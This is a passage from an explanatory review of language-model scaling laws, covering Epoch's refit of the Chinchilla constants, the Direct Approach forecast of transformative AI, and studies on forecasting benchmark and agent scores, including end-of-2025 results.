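$$\text{Hoffmann: } L = 406.4/N^{0.3392} + 410.7/D^{0.2849} + 1.6934$$

$$\text{Epoch: } L = 482.01/N^{0.3478} + 2085.43/D^{0.3658} + 1.8172$$

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

| | Hoffmann | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Loss from finite size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
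| Loss from finite data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Total with ten times the parameters and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The gap between the totals grows from 0.05 to 0.08. With Hoffmann's constants as printed, the first total is 1.94, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.07 instead. As scale increases further, the gap approaches 0.12, the difference between the two floors.

Epoch's and Hoffmann's constants differ most on the loss from finite data. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the loss from finite data times its exponent b equals the loss from finite size times its exponent a. With Epoch's constants, both products are 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model is close to optimal. With Hoffmann's, they are 0.041 for data and 0.029 for size, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more data. Epoch calculates that Hoffmann's third method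 implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted law implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's group used.

The replication therefore changed the constants but supported the main conclusion. The new constants are still uncertain. Putting the five excluded models back raises b from 0.37 to 0.45, and at 10²⁶ FLOP or more the refitted law is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

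### Checks on the replication

*Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 post on the blog The Shape of Code, extracted the data again and got model sizes that differed from Epoch's by about 10%. The figure's size axis has no tick marks, and Epoch had estimated the scale from the positions of the labels. The post used a dashed line labelled 40 billion as a reference. Besiroglu replied that this line was at about 39.5 billion, and a neighbouring plot showed it at 39.55 billion.

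That reply answers most of the criticism. With the line at 39.55 billion, Epoch's positions for 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million are exactly right for a logarithmic scale. Even with the blogger's corrected sizes, both exponents in the main fit stayed the same to two decimal places.

Hoffmann's paper lists the parameter counts and dimensions of 50 models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) applied a standard formula to those dimensions and got a different parameter count for every model. The difference averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. Refitting the law with the alternative counts did not significantly change any constant, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

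They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changes A but leaves the exponents alone. Adding the same number to every count distorts the fit more, because 40 million extra parameters nearly double the smallest model and hardly affect the largest. As the added amount went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, a rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters no longer stayed constant as compute grew. Kaplan's missing layer was an error of this second kind, since it mattered most for small models.

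### What rested on the constants

Unlike the other two methods, the joint law predicts the loss for any combination of size and data, which is why many people had used Hoffmann's constants for other purposes. Besiroglu and colleagues listed estimates of how far to shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, estimates of carbon emissions from training, and an influential blog post about running out of training data. They warned that many such results might need revision, including some of Epoch's own.

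One of those was the Direct Approach, a method for estimating an upper bound on the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the fact that a language model learns to imitate human text. The model's excess loss is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a human or the model wrote the text. If the excess loss halves, the judge has to read twice as much to be equally sure. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, and Epoch's staff guessed that they need around 50 times as much. Barnett and Besiroglu work out how low the excess loss must be for a model to fool an expert for the length of a scientific paper, then use Hoffmann's law to convert that loss into compute.

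The method's main assumption is that if experts cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. The result is an upper bound because a model might become competent without imitating humans perfectly. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, points out that the method also assumes current scaling laws will continue to hold. This is a strong assumption, since the estimates extend to more than ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's compute.

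Epoch's refit predicts a higher loss than Hoffmann's law, yet it leads the Direct Approach to forecast earlier dates. The refit assigns more of the loss to the irreducible floor, so the excess above the floor at Chinchilla's size is 0.16 instead of 0.23. The excess also falls faster with compute. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and training data, halving the excess takes about 49 times the compute under Epoch's constants and 88 times under Hoffmann's. After six halvings, the compute requirements differ by a factor of more than 30.

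Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's notebook with both sets of constants for *Now THIS is forecasting*, its May 2024 guide to the method. The new constants lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median arrival date from 2054 to 2044. Other inputs matter even more. In the interactive version, requiring a model to fool the judge for ten times as much text delayed the median arrival date by 24 years.

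Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* still uses Hoffmann's rounded exponents, with A printed as 306 instead of 406, and gives a median of 2029. Its last listed update was in March 2024, a month before the replication came out. Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch intended to update the model, but there is no sign of that update in the published version.

### How much depends on the fitting choices

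Most scaling laws have never been re-analyzed this closely, and many papers leave out the details needed to do it. Of the 51 papers reviewed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 15 do not explain how they count parameters or compute. Differences in this counting account for the largest single correction in Porian's table. Only 13 of the 51 papers train any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer also refitted the joint law themselves, using Epoch's recovered data, Porian's runs and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied one choice at a time:

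- **Starting values.** On Epoch's data, a search that began at Hoffmann's published constants ended up almost exactly there, even though a wider search found a better fit. This is a second way to arrive at Hoffmann's constants without finding the best ones.
- **Learning rate.** Using one learning rate for all their models, instead of the best one for each, changed the law dramatically.
- **Model sizes.** Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.
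- **Parameter counts.** On Porian's runs, leaving out the embedding parameters, which represent the input tokens, gave a substantially different law, and the difference grew with scale.
- **Error measure.** Changing how the fit penalizes errors had a smaller effect, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range.

Some of these refits deliberately discard useful data, so their results vary more than those of careful groups normally would. The most worrying result is that the estimated optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depended on the range of ratios in the data. For budgets above 10²² FLOP, the estimated optimum was below 18 when the fit included only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when it included only models with at least 22.

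## Can benchmark scores be forecast from scale?

A future model's loss alone is not enough to predict how it will do on an exam or a coding test. Image recognition clearly illustrates the problem Villalobos described with transfer between very different tasks.

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) collected the results of more than 4,800 training runs at Google, with models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Each model had learned to classify photographs from one of two large collections. The group then measured accuracy on more than 20 other image tasks, usually by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on top of it with a few labelled pictures per category. As accuracy on the original collection rose, accuracy on the other tasks improved less and less, and on several tasks it stopped improving well below 100%.

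That level depended on which dataset the model had trained on, so the difficulty of the downstream task can't be the whole explanation. Among models with similar upstream accuracy, the one that did best on one task could do much worse on another than the best model for that task. Penalizing large weights more heavily in the network's last layer even lowered upstream accuracy while raising downstream accuracy.

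### From compute to loss to score

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tested whether language models' scores are more predictable. The data covered 11 architectures at 36 model sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. The method has three steps:

1. A scaling law converts each model's parameters and training data into an estimated loss. Owen expresses this as the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between size and data.
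2. A sigmoid relates that quantity to the benchmark score.
3. The back-test leaves out the largest models, fits the sigmoid to the rest and compares its predictions with the scores left out.

Forecasts of overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection, were off by an average of 6 percentage points across a tenfold rise in compute. Single tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger ones, particularly tasks scored by multiple choice. The method also requires some of the fitted models to have made progress already, because a steep rise is hard to predict from models that are all doing badly.

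Average scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. If a benchmark has 25 tasks and the forecast for each is typically off by 20 points, with independent errors, the error in the average is about 20/√25, or 4 points. Averaging also smooths out sudden improvements, since different tasks improve at different scales. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the tasks share. If a better training method raises every score by 5 points, the forecast for the average is also 5 points too low.

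### Why multiple-choice scores jump

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found a reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from scale. They tested five model families on 12 benchmarks, tracking each question separately as compute increased. A model's choice is the listed answer to which it gives the highest probability, so its score depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one.

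Here is an invented question with four possible answers. Their probabilities add up to less than 1 because a language model also assigns some probability to other text.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Right answer's share of the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 29% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 36% | 0 |
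| Large | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 48% | 1 |

A perfect forecast of the right answer's probability would not have predicted the scores in this example, because they also depend on the probability of answer B. From the small model to the medium one, the right answer becomes five times as likely, but the score stays at 0. From the medium model to the large one, the right answer's probability rises by only a fifth, but the score rises to 1 because answer B is now less likely than the right answer.

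In the group's main example, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer rose very regularly with compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the group instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Correlations between compute and the final score were weaker still. The Brier score gives partial credit for probability on the right answer, but using it did not restore predictability because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

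Schaeffer and colleagues add that these movements do not simply average out over many questions. The average probability of the right answer doesn't show how often a particular wrong answer is more probable, which makes it hard to calculate accuracy from that average. Accuracy itself may still follow a smooth trend, which a forecaster can fit directly.

### Two apparently conflicting results

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that downstream performance scales reliably. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or had no visible trend.

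Changing the experimental setup could also change the trend. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found different trends for three of them. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The groups used different model architectures and task formats, including different numbers of answer choices.

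Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion at Apple. They predicted accuracy, Q, directly from training compute:

$$-\log Q = A/C^{\alpha}$$

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If Q is 37% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises accuracy to 53%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 67%.

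The group fitted this power law to runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for BNSL with one break. Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks, but the power law's margins were larger on average. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the power law was off by 5.6 points and BNSL by 8.1. In a separate comparison, predicting the probability of the right answer and then converting it to accuracy gave errors of 4 to 5 points, which the group attributes to errors accumulating over the two steps.

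The two studies differ in more than their results:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46, including some from BIG-Bench | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Models | Earlier models trained on several text collections | Their own models, trained with one recipe |
| Predictor | Loss | Training compute |
| Test | Whether scores follow a simple curve | Error on larger, held-out runs |

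The disagreement is partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie's group counted a sudden, S-shaped improvement as irregular, while Krajewski's formula can follow one that has already begun. Krajewski's group also fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which removes the range of scores where forecasting is hardest.

The choice of tasks and training data probably explains more. A quarter of Krajewski's training data was code and maths, which suits several of the 12 benchmarks. The group also trained on general web text alone, keeping the formula and the rest of the recipe unchanged. Scores on code and maths then stayed near chance, and only eight of the benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance, so the change of data removed most of the trend from the other four.

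Extrapolation distance explains less of the disagreement, because many of Lourie's tasks had no simple trend even within the measured range. However, Krajewski's error of 2 points at 6.7 times the compute is weak evidence about how large the error would be at 100 times.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, provide direct evidence that differences between models matter for forecasting. They fitted sigmoids and BNSL to one set of training runs, then tested them on model families with different data, sizes and, in one case, a different architecture. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the original models, even though both formulas used the correct future loss. Their alternative is a small neural network that takes as input the accuracy over the first fifth of a training run and the loss on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks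 was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the sigmoid.

Loss on general text is also a poor way to compare different kinds of finished model. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Ranking by loss scored 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true order. Ranking by how closely each model's predictions matched worked solutions from other AI models scored 0.81. Similar measures also roughly halved the error when the group extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold rise in compute.

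### How far ahead pass rates can be predicted

Many newer benchmarks ask a model to produce a solution and check whether it works, so listed wrong answers can't affect the score. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested forecasts for this kind of benchmark in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), using the Pythia models and 128 problems from GSM8K. They tried to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less, adding progressively larger models to the fit.

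When compute was the predictor, forecasts became useful only once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude with 10,000 attempts per problem. Even with models close to the target, the typical error for a single attempt was around 10% of the negative log of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, forecasts would typically fall between 3.7% and 6.7%.

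The group also fit a law that forecasts scores from the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The law's constants hardly changed when the largest models in the fit used 100,000 times less compute than the target model, though its final predictions were about as accurate as those of the other laws. Its practical drawback is that a forecaster has to know or predict that probability for a model that does not exist yet.

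As in reinforcement learning, a fitted ceiling applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. With the fewest attempts per problem, the compute law levelled off at a negative log pass rate of about 2, which corresponds to solving 14% of the problems at any model size. Krajewski's largest models, whose training data included maths, scored about 58% on the same benchmark, judging from their absolute and relative errors.

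### Do the curves hold for later models?

Training recipes keep changing, so a forecaster also needs to know how quickly a curve goes out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of openly available models. Most had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should not exceed. They then tested each boundary on models from the following three months.

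On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models should be above the boundary, so a 2-point error can mean that twice as many are. The sigmoid had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The group tested only the range of compute that both sets of models covered, so the result concerns stability over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

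Competition maths was the main exception, as newer models kept exceeding the boundary. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable maths score rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These comparisons fix the number of parameters but not the compute, so some of the gain may come from longer training. When Zhang and colleagues checked models released up to March 2026, the older boundaries mostly still held, except in maths, where models with the most compute scored well above them.

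### Forecasts with dates

Forecasting from release dates avoids some of this difficulty. A trend over time combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and better post-training. It also works for companies that no longer publish their training compute. But the forecast assumes that the combined rate of improvement will stay the same.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) applied this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. The paper extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and used a sigmoid to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. In back-tests on the best models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 19.7 when the Elo ratings were predicted from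 compute. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the back-tests gave little evidence about a forecast for the following January.

The group made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly reported one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one. Epoch AI later reported the actual scores for the end of 2025, along with predictions from 421 people AI Digest had surveyed around the start of that year.

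| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Pimpale, simple agent | Pimpale, best public agent | Survey median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

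The opening scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which arrived shortly before the new year. The final scores are the best reported, so for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench they are fairly compared with the forecast for the best public agent. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. They had noted that developers had so far put much less effort into Cybench, so its past scores may have understated what the models could do.

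The comparison for RE-Bench is less fair, because the forecast of 0.73 assumed little effort to improve the agent and the result of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five of the seven tasks. A score of 1 matches the human experts' baseline. Still, Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result came about a year before their central date, close to the early end of a very wide range. They had warned that progress might be faster than forecast because their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before answering.

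The survey median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and within a point on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40% predicted, 40.7% actual). On the other two benchmarks in the table, its errors were similar to the trend's. It overestimated SWE-Bench Verified by 7 points, a large error given that the score rose by only 9 points over the year, and underestimated Cybench, a test of hacking ability, by 20 points. According to Epoch AI, some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores.

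The same respondents forecast revenue much less accurately. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives about $19 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each of the survey's five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the actual result, compared with 58% for revenue.
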